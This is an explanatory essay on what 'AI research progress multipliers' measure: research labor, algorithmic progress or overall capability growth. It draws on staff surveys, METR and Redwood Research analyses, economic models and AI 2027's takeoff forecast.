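# What an AI research progress multiplier multiplies: research labor, algorithmic progress or overall capability growth

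## What drives AI progress, and the three things a speedup can apply to

An AI research progress multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes because AI systems help with it. Forecasters use such multipliers to estimate when AI might reach a given level of ability, and AI companies use them to judge how far their models have begun to automate the companies' own research. But "AI makes AI research 4x faster" can mean at least three things. It can mean that researchers get their work done four times as fast, that the methods for building AI improve four times as fast, or that AI systems gain ability four times as fast, counting gains from both bigger computing budgets and better methods.

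In its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is the technical document a company publishes about a model), the AI company Anthropic reported a 4x productivity uplift among its staff. Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, examined what the figure meant in the essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be as well off if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour without using AI. The essay's author thought this very unlikely, but would move their median forecast for the automation of coding from about four years away to about 1.3 years if they came to believe it. In the same system card, Anthropic also discussed a 2x speedup of "overall progress", which is a different quantity from staff productivity.

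### How research turns into more capable models

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI development as a chain of inputs and outputs. Researchers, with some help from existing AI, produce better algorithms. These algorithms and computing power ("compute") together produce more capable models.

In practice, a researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, trains a small model to see whether the change helps, and keeps it if it does. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, describes teams that try ideas at a very small scale first, test the better ones in somewhat larger runs, and use those that still help in the company's big training run. Compute is therefore used both in the search for better algorithms (experiment compute) and in the run that produces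 the model (training compute).

Experiments appear to use far more compute than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and they cite estimates with similar ratios for Chinese companies. These are outside estimates, and they count every run that did not directly shape a released product as an experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead imagine a company that puts most of its compute into the big training run and divides the rest among its teams.

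People disagree about how much the search for better algorithms depends on researchers and how much on experiments. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck even if cognitive labor became abundant, because finding better algorithms often takes expensive runs. They also thought that AI could get more insight out of the same compute by designing better experiments and choosing better projects. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind AI 2027, has a separate term for this, "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and at selecting and learning from experiments.

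The chain becomes a loop when more capable models help with the next round of research. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, Tom Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill say the most uncertain relationship in the model is how much an increase in capability raises the rate of algorithmic improvement. A progress multiplier is an attempt to quantify some part of that relationship.

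### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in how efficiently AI developers turn compute into capability. Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. They fix a level of capability and find how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If half as much is enough a year later, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Some writers prefer the term "software progress" because better data and training techniques count too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, treats the two terms as nearly equivalent on its topic page *AI software progress*.

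*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It fitted a formula relating a model's skill at predicting text to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given level of skill halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

One can also hold compute fixed and measure how much more capable models become. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. In one of its comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-5, released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that treating this as a monthly rate would imply a gain of 5 to the 12th power in a year, or more than 200 million times. Two companies' methods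 can differ in quality at the same moment, so comparing one model from each does not give a reliable rate of progress.

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which puts both sources of progress on one scale. A company that trains with ten times the compute, on algorithms three times as efficient, raises its effective compute thirtyfold. By this measure, its model should be about as capable as one trained with thirty times the compute on the old algorithms. Using a simple extrapolation, Ho and colleagues estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms were worth a factor of about 22,000 and physical compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times.

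Factors this large are easier to compare as doublings, because doublings can be added. A factor of 22,000 is about 14.4 doublings and a factor of a million is about 19.9, for a total of 34.3, so algorithms supplied about 42% of the growth. (Estimates of the algorithmic share for recent years differ.) Doublings also suit the usual picture of capability, in which each doubling of compute raises capability by roughly the same amount. Compute needs that halve every eight months correspond to 1.5 doublings a year, or a factor of about 2.8. Ho's best guess for the recent pace, counting all stages of training, is 10x a year, or 3.3 doublings, but his 80% interval runs from 2x to 50x, or from one doubling to more than five.

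Effective compute is a simplification, and its weakest assumption is that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 operations, the trend gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from running a few old inventions on bigger machines, and faster research alone would not speed that part up. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

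Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, cuts the compute needed to match an existing model, often drastically, but it doesn't show how to build a better model than the largest one already trained. A measure of compute saved can therefore show a large gain even when the most capable models have not improved.

### Levels and rates

Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute are levels, meaning each has a value on a given day. Their growth speeds are rates, and research labor is a flow, measured in work done per week. All three multipliers apply to rates or flows.

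At a hypothetical laboratory working without help from AI, effective compute doubles three times a year, so it grows 8x. Two of those doublings come from better algorithms (4x) and one from more training compute (2x).

Suppose a lucky discovery makes the laboratory's algorithms twice as efficient overnight. Its effective compute grows 16x that year instead of 8x, then 8x again the next year. If AI help instead doubles the rate at which effective compute grows, the laboratory gets six doublings a year, a factor of 64, for as long as the doubled rate lasts. "Twice as fast" means that a year's worth of progress arrives in six months, not that the year ends with twice as much effective compute.

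The equations of the field keep the two apart. Cunningham and colleagues begin from a standard economic model of innovation, which one can write as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is research labor, and λ and β are constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is above zero, good ideas get harder to find: as A rises, the same staff produce slower and slower growth, and only a growing L keeps the rate steady.

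*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses an equation of the same form, but with experiment compute in place of labor. Taken literally, this implies that speeding up researchers would not make algorithms improve any faster. The paper makes this assumption partly to keep the model simple and relaxes it in an appendix, so it is best read as a limiting case. It still shows that the effect of a speedup can depend heavily on which inputs a model assumes drive algorithmic progress.

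A multiplier above 1 is also compatible with steady growth. If AI help doubles a laboratory's rate of progress and the multiplier then stays at 2, the laboratory progresses at a faster but constant rate. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where the growth rate itself rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs such as human labor and training compute held fixed. By their rough calibration, this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate about 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising.

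### Where the three multipliers attach

The labor multiplier, which comes at the start of the chain, is the factor by which AI increases a company's effective research labor. Unless someone specifies otherwise, a labor multiplier of 4 means that the staff with AI are as useful as the same staff would be without AI if they all worked four times as fast.

The algorithmic multiplier applies one step later, to the output of research. It measures how much faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than without it. AI 2027 calls this the "AI R&D progress multiplier".

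The overall multiplier comes at the end of the chain. It is how much faster AI capabilities grow because of AI help, counting growth in training compute as part of progress.

| Multiplier | What it multiplies | The illustrative laboratory without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Research labor done each week | One week of staff work per week |
| Algorithmic | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2 doublings a year |
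| Overall | Growth in effective compute, as a stand-in for capability | 3 doublings a year |

The algorithmic multiplier depends on experiment compute as well as the labor multiplier, and the overall multiplier depends on training compute as well as the algorithmic one. Speeding up researchers does not by itself increase either kind of compute. AI may eventually increase both, because more capable models earn more revenue, which companies can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic loops in their fullest model but leave them out of their main calibration, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

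### The world without AI help

Each of these numbers is the ratio of a company's rate with AI help to the rate it would have had without that help. Nobody observes the second rate, the without-AI baseline, and people define it differently. Redwood Research's definition of a labor speedup allows a baseline with either no AI or only the AI available in 2020. For algorithmic progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a baseline that excludes help from AI systems made after 2024. The two baselines are similar only if AI gave researchers little help between 2020 and 2024.

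Last year's pace is a poor substitute for the baseline, which is how fast a company would progress this year without AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of chips grows about 3.3x a year. A company with twice the people and three times the chips might well speed up with no help from AI, so a comparison with last year can overstate AI's effect. The comparison can also understate AI's effect, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company's effective compute doubled three times last year and three times again this year, but would have doubled only twice this year without AI. Its overall multiplier is 1.5, although its pace has not changed.

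Similarly, a growth rate measured at a real company today already includes whatever help AI gave, so it is not a without-AI baseline. The illustrative laboratory avoids this problem because its three doublings a year are defined as what it would achieve with no AI help.

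## Speedups of research labor

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defines the labor multiplier more exactly in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. AI accelerates a company's research labor Y times if it helps the company make more powerful AIs as much as having the employees "run Y times faster" would. The faster employees have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. The company with AI may spend as much on AI assistance as on salaries, and it gets a reasonable period, such as six months, to adapt its work to the AI. The definition excludes hardware research.

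Greenblatt warned in the same post that a 5x acceleration of labor would not necessarily make research 5x faster, since compute may matter too. He chose to measure labor because he wanted to describe how capable an AI is. Two people can agree that an AI triples the usefulness of a company's staff but disagree about how much limited compute slows research, or how much progress comes from bigger training runs.

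A reader of the post pointed out that, under this definition, even a fairly weak AI might count as a large acceleration of labor if it helps train reasoning models. Companies train these models partly with other AIs that generate data or grade answers, and without any AI, a company might be unable to train one at all, however fast its staff worked. Greenblatt replied that he means only AI that does work employees might otherwise do, or typically do, and he conceded that this makes the definition less precise.

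### Four notions of uplift

Greenblatt distinguishes four possible meanings of "productivity uplift" in his Redwood Research essay on Mythos.

Before AI, each member of a hypothetical ten-person team spent 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing experiments, reading results and going to meetings. AI now lets them write code eight times as fast but does not help with the rest. They still spend 20 hours a week on each, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else.

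*Acceleration of current work* is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. Each person would have spent 160 hours on the code instead of 20, and still 20 hours on the rest. Each person therefore did 180 hours of work in 40 hours, which is an acceleration of 4.5x.

*Serial labor acceleration* is the labor multiplier in its usual sense, the comparison with faster people. For this team it should be lower than 4.5x. Much of the new code was worth writing only because it had become cheap, and people who were faster at everything would put some of their extra time to better use. Suppose the team's leaders would be just as happy with no AI and a staff that did everything 2.8 times as fast. (A standard formula, explained below, gives this figure.)

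*Parallel labor acceleration* is the factor by which the team would have to grow to do equally well without AI, if the new people had the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company. Extra people are less useful than extra speed, so this factor is higher. Under the harsh assumption described in the next part, it is about 13x, or 130 people.

The *fraction of work done by AI* depends on how work is counted. If AI writes 95% of the team's lines of code, one could say the fraction is 95%, at least for coding. Measured in hours, it is 78%, because AI saved 140 of the 180 hours the week's work would have taken. Greenblatt finds it hard to convert a number like the share of AI-written lines into a serial acceleration. People may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear how much of the work to credit to them.

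| Notion | What one compares with the team as it is now | The example team |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of current work | The same tasks, done without AI | 4.5x |
| Serial labor acceleration | Faster people without AI | 2.8x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | More people without AI | About 13x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | No comparison; a share of lines or hours | 95% or 78% |

Time savings also depend on which tasks are counted. The team's old week, with 20 hours of hand-written code, would now take 22.5 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.8x. The new week, with eight times the code, gives a speedup of 4.5x. METR (2026), a report on a survey of 349 technical workers, discusses this ambiguity and gives the example of an academic who starts making small websites with AI. If the websites take a tenth of the working week and would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speedup for the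 whole week is 3.9x (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if there was little need for the websites.

A second METR study (METR, 2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the study compared this with the time people actually spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures measure acceleration only for the part of current work that people gave to the agent. The study's author thinks the true productivity multiplier is substantially lower and treats the savings as a soft upper bound.

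### The parallelization penalty

A company with ten times the staff would normally do less research than a company whose staff work ten times as fast. Many steps in research have to happen in order, because a researcher needs the result of one experiment before choosing the next. Working faster speeds up these steps more than adding people does. A larger staff also spends more time explaining things to one another, and different people are more likely to try the same idea.

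A simple way to express the penalty is to raise the increase in staff to a power below 1:

serial equivalent = (increase in staff)^p

If p were 1, people and speed would be interchangeable. With p = 0.4, which is a harsh penalty, ten times the staff is equivalent to 10^0.4, or about 2.5x, serial speed, and a hundred times the staff to only 6.3x. A company would need 32 times the staff to match a 4x serial acceleration. With p = 0.7, it would need only about seven times the staff, so the result depends heavily on the exponent. Saying that an AI is "as useful as ten times the people" can therefore be a very different claim from saying that it is "as useful as people who are ten times as fast".

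Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, treat the two separately for a similar reason. They describe hypothetical companies that differ in number of researchers, serial working time, and compute. They argue that if a company with fewer researchers and less time would make much less algorithmic progress than today's companies, then one with a very large number of automated researchers should make much more.

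There is a little survey evidence on the penalty. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. METR expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, since dividing one person's job among several people is inefficient, but did not clearly find this. I don't take this as strong evidence against a harsh penalty, because sharing one job between two people is easier than making a whole company ten times as large, and respondents had trouble with questions of this kind.

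The penalty also matters for newer figures about AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. If each agent-workday were equal to a human workday and needed no supervision, this would be like having 4.1 times the staff, which at p = 0.4 is worth about 1.8x serial speed. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. On the other hand, an agent may get more done in an hour than a person does. The 3.1 figure measures the volume of agent work, so converting it into a labor multiplier requires knowing how useful that work was.

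### From faster coding to a faster researcher

Coding uplift applies to only one part of a researcher's job. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tries to estimate how much a large increase in code speeds up a researcher's work overall. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

He starts from a figure that Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (merging means adding finished code to the shared codebase). Kwa then assumes that the value of research depends on code and on everything else according to the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

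value = (code)^c × (other work)^(1−c)

If the amount of code grows by a factor M and other work stays the same, the value of research grows by M^c, where c is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets c at one half, so for M = 8 the serial labor acceleration is 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

The 8x is a measure of output, and it is only equal to the coding uplift if people spend as much time coding as before. In general,

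growth in code = coding uplift × (coding time now ÷ coding time before)

Someone who codes 16 times as fast but spends half as much time on it produces eight times the code. Whether people spend more or less time coding as it gets faster depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If a researcher can replace careful thought with many quick experiments, more coding is worthwhile. If a person has to think about the results of every extra program, coding soon stops being the bottleneck and people move to other tasks.

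Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. When σ is lower, code and other work are complements and each needs the other, and when it is higher they are substitutes. Kwa repeats the calculation with a more general formula that allows any value of σ, on the assumption that researchers divide their time in the best way:

| σ | Implied coding uplift | Time spent coding now | Serial acceleration |
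|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The coding uplift varies greatly down the table, but the last column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would produce eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their time on it, so a smaller uplift explains the 8x. Kwa also argues that σ is probably at least 0.5, because it is hard to believe that Anthropic's contributors code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time on code. If code and other work were perfect complements, output could never rise above 2x.

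Coding uplift is a less useful starting point than code output for estimating serial acceleration. If we know only that people code eight times as fast, Kwa's general formula gives a serial acceleration of about 2.2x if σ is 0.5 and 4.5x if σ is 2. He concludes that code output is probably the better measure, since it also reflects how people choose to spend their time.

The cancellation depends partly on the code output multiple, M, being eight. To a first approximation, the effect of σ on the result is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. If Anthropic's code output grew to 20 times the old level, the same formulas would give anything from 3.4x to 6.0x for σ between 0.5 and 2. The method will become less informative if code output keeps growing.

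The result is also much more sensitive to c than to σ. Kwa set c to one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the Cobb-Douglas result is exactly 2x, and with 30% it is below 1.9x.

### What the extra code is worth

The basic calculation treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a script that someone runs once, more than high-stakes code. Kwa splits code into these two kinds and assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If each kind took half of coding time before AI, the 8x implies a speedup of 22.6x for low-stakes code and 2.8x for high-stakes code, and a serial acceleration of 2.49x. When he varies the low-stakes share of coding time from 90% to 30%,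 the serial acceleration ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x. Other assumptions about how the two kinds of code substitute for each other change these results by up to 17%.

All of this still assumes that a line of code is worth as much as a similar line was before AI. If half of research time is spent on coding and the real increase in code is 4x, the serial acceleration falls to 2x. That would happen if half of the measured increase were illusory, and Kwa gives three ways it could be.

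AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 experiment, which randomly assigned coding tasks to be done with or without AI, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Only ten developers had usable data, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same factor applied at Anthropic, code output adjusted for the extra lines would have grown about 4.4x instead of 8x, and the model with two kinds of code would give 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he doesn't think that newer models are much wordier.

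People may also write code that they would not have bothered with before. Kwa's examples at METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Kwa already assumes in his formulas that additional code is worth less and less, so this is a further problem only if there is more of this code than he allows for.

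Finally, the formulas assume that researchers spend their time wherever it helps research most. They may instead spend more time coding because coding with AI is fun. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, which is some reason not to trust people's sense of what is helping them. Kwa points out that the result was partly due to inexperience with AI, which is less of an issue at Anthropic.

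Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone. It would be higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job; for example, a 1.3x speedup of all other work would raise 2.83x to 3.22x. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from one metric. Rush argues that if the code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a serial acceleration of only about 1.6x. I think Rush's objection is strong, because neither discount is extreme and together they bring the result well below 2x.

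### What staff say about themselves

Anthropic's 4x figure for Mythos Preview comes from a survey of technical staff on the productivity uplift they experienced "relative to zero AI assistance". Anthropic reports that the answers varied widely and that their geometric mean was on the order of 4x. METR describes the survey as a 130-person Slack poll. The Mythos system card doesn't include the survey question. In the card, Anthropic does mention uplift "on individual tasks" and says that such uplift doesn't translate one-for-one into faster research.

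An earlier survey at the company, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was more specific. Staff chose among answers such as getting "20-40% more done in the same time". These answers measure the amount of output, so a person could truthfully pick a high one even if nobody needed the extra work. Employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a productivity boost of 50%.

Greenblatt's main objection to the 4x figure is that it is unclear what it measures. When the Mythos card came out, there was almost no public information about how Anthropic had run the survey or how seriously it took the result, though Anthropic has since released more details in the system card for Opus 4.7. If 4x meant that the median employee would take four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, it would be far less remarkable than a 4x serial acceleration. Greenblatt guessed, with low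 confidence, that serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x overall and about 1.75x for research engineering alone. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, suggests how much the wording can matter. The median answer was 3x when METR asked about speed (how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI), but between 1.4x and 2x on three differently worded questions about the value of their work. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, which would inflate their answers. If so, the 4x is an acceleration of current work, like the example team's 4.5x, and could be compatible with a serial acceleration of 2x or less.

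The value questions are closer to serial acceleration, but the results may not carry over to AI companies, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and 37% of the sample were academics and PhD students. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were overstating. METR's own employees, who know the research on how people overestimate AI's help, reported the smallest gains of any group. Greenblatt would prefer a survey of employees who understand the different notions of uplift, even if the sample is unrepresentative, and METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity.

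### Estimates from the second half of 2026

AI Futures Project now uses coding uplift as one of its main ways to forecast when AI will automate coding. In the group's August 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift at the leading AI companies is 2x. The group tracks uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1x means no help, and Kokotajlo's median estimate is that it doubles every five months. He expects that at an uplift of about 20x, a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. If that rate holds, going from 2x to 20x would take about 21 months, because uplift minus one would rise from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings.

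The doubling time relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken at face value, uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities, and Kokotajlo uses five months, partly out of deference to Greenblatt and to his co-author Eli Lifland. He admits that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the growth is still informative unless the bias has been growing too. I also think the two surveys are not very comparable. The 1.25x was the median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4x was a geometric mean from a different poll. The group also treats the 4x as a coding uplift, although Anthropic described it as a general productivity uplift.

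The same update mentions a newer, private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7x for all AI research labor. Anthropic later judged, in July, that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but that threshold concerns overall progress, not research labor alone.

| Estimate | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff poll | About 4x | Self-reported productivity, possibly acceleration of current work |
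| METR survey, speed | 3x | Acceleration of current work, technical workers in general |
| METR survey, value | 1.4x–2x | Value of one person's work, close to serial acceleration |
| Kwa | About 2.5x | Serial acceleration of Anthropic's researchers by coding agents |
| Greenblatt, April | 1.55x | Serial acceleration at Anthropic |
| Greenblatt, cited in August | 1.7x | All AI research labor |
| Kokotajlo, August | 2x | Coding uplift only |

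Kwa's and Kokotajlo's numbers are further apart than the 2.5x and 2x suggest. If AI only doubles the useful output of coding, and coding was half of the job, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a serial acceleration of 1.4x. To reach Greenblatt's 1.7x, AI would also have to speed up the other half of the job by about 1.4x. But under Kwa's basic model, the coding uplift would have to be roughly 5x to 23x to explain Anthropic's 8x. The two views are consistent only if a typical new line of code is worth about a quarter of an old one. Anthropic could partly settle this with internal data on how its researchers divide their time and what the new code is for.

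## Speedups of algorithmic progress: the AI 2027 definition

AI 2027's "AI R&D progress multiplier" is meant to measure how much sooner better algorithms arrive, which doesn't require first deciding what a line of AI-written code is worth. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress as it normally would, and the other may not use AI for this purpose. Neither may increase its compute much. The multiplier is the number of weeks the project would need, without any post-2024 AI, to make the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with it. If the project without the newer AI needs five weeks to get as far as the other gets in one, the multiplier is 5.

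N includes the effect of compute bottlenecks. If researchers with AI write code instantly but wait days for an experiment to finish, the wait limits N. However, N excludes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A faster project uses up the easy ideas sooner, but Kokotajlo and Lifland chose not to lower the multiplier for this. They wanted to treat the effect separately in their forecast, and the obvious corrections depend heavily on details such as whether one takes the logarithm of the progress measure.

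Suppose a project without AI would double its algorithmic efficiency in one year, double it again over the next two years, and a third time over the four years after that. With a constant multiplier of 2, the three doublings take six months, one year and two years. Algorithms always improve twice as fast as people alone would improve them from the same starting point, but the third doubling with AI still takes longer than the first would have taken without it. (The illustrative laboratory, with its steady two doublings a year, ignores this effect.)

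### What the project without AI may do

Kokotajlo and Lifland add several clarifications in an appendix, which they admit seem inelegant.

The project without AI can still use AI in a "static role". AIs can generate training data, take part in distillation, or be the subjects of experiments, but they can't improve the training process, choose experiments or write the code for them. A company could keep running a fixed recipe in which one model writes practice problems for another, but a person would have to think of any change to the recipe. This helps with the objection about reasoning models that a reader raised to Greenblatt's definition of labor acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland want to count only help with the kinds of work that human researchers do now. Some cases will still be unclear. A model that grades answers is part of the recipe, but if it also decides which problems to keep,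 it is arguably doing a researcher's job.

For the human staff in the comparison, Kokotajlo and Lifland use the workforce and compute of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, projected from past growth as if nobody had automated any research. To find another company's multiplier, they imagine OpenBrain's projected staff using that company's latest AIs and compare them with the same staff without AI.

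They chose this baseline because a company's real staff can change while its AI stays the same. Suppose AI makes algorithms improve ten times as fast as a company's 1,000 researchers could manage alone. The company then dismisses 900 people whose work the AI had already taken over, and progress continues as before. If the remaining 100 would be a third as fast as the original 1,000 without AI, a multiplier based on current staff would jump from 10 to 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect AIs to make better use of a large supply of compute than people would, so a delivery of new chips would raise the multiplier too.

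The drawback is that the number doesn't describe any real company's situation very well. In particular, one can't multiply the output of a company's current staff by it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this definition the least bad solution they have found.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also limit compute scaling to a small amount, such as 1% of the project's computing power, and the largest training run may grow by at most 1% in total. The project may use this allowance only to try out improved algorithms. Without a limit, a company could double its training compute, get a better model and count the gain as research. They concede that the restriction may be too strict and that a clean line is hard to draw. Some algorithmic improvements pay off only in much larger runs, so the comparison leaves out most of their benefit.

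### From human-only years to calendar time

The takeoff forecast gives a multiplier for each of four milestones. The first is a *superhuman coder*. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 agents of this AI for every human researcher, and each agent does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all AI research, including choosing experiments.

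A *superintelligent AI researcher* is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin between the best and median researchers at the company. The margin is measured in doublings, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings). *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar advantage over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

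| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Forecast calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 instead | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the multiplier of 5 as just a guess, built from ways that fast coding could save time and compute. The multiplier of 25 is based mostly on surveys of researchers. A superhuman AI researcher gives a company 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect algorithms to improve only 25 times as fast, largely because experiments need compute.

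The "human-only" years are the time people would need to get from one milestone to the next. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that people have built a superhuman coder but may not use it for research. The number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, and nobody may train a system with more compute than the superhuman coder took. Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier gives the sped-up time, so four human-only years become almost ten months at 5x and about two months at 25x.

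In the simulation, the multiplier rises exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. If H is the human-only time, m₁ the multiplier at the start and m₂ the multiplier at the end, and if the multiplier depends on how much of the gap the project has crossed, then

calendar time = (H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

This gives 0.30 years for the 19 human-only years after the superhuman AI researcher and 0.16 years for the next 95, both in agreement with the published medians. It gives 0.4 years for the first gap. The published figure for that gap is slightly lower because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

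In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that this simple division is legitimate because the human-only years and the multiplier refer to the same stage of research, so ideas are equally hard to find in both. He also says the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask anyone about human-only years. The estimates for the last gap show how serious this is, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years.

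### Discoveries that people would never make

A multiplier of 100 means that a year of research with AI achieves what people would need a century to do without it. But Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AIs may eventually make discoveries that human civilization would never make, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. In that case, research without AI would never catch up, and the multiplier would be infinite.

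AI 2027 expresses uncertainty about how to count discoveries that people could never make. Its multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, a figure it suggests reading loosely. Superintelligent AIs might be 1,000 times as fast as people in some domains, much faster in others and infinitely faster in the rest, which in effect "averages out" to a million. But an ordinary average that includes infinity is itself infinite. A finite multiplier requires either leaving out the discoveries that people could never make or deciding how many ordinary discoveries each of them is worth.

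The problem could arise well before the multiplier reaches a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million-year upper estimate for the last gap is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress without more training compute would slow dramatically before reaching superintelligence. In practice, people would never cross a gap that took them a million years. The 2,000x for artificial superintelligence therefore makes most sense as a speedup of research that people could still do.

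### Different research and different ways of measuring it

AI help may also change which research a company does. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies with superhuman coders to invest more in work that needs little compute, such as building complicated scaffolds (the software around a model that helps it use tools and work through long tasks). Without AI, the same company might have spent its time making training more efficient. For simplicity, Kokotajlo and Lifland ask readers to reduce such differences to a single dimension.

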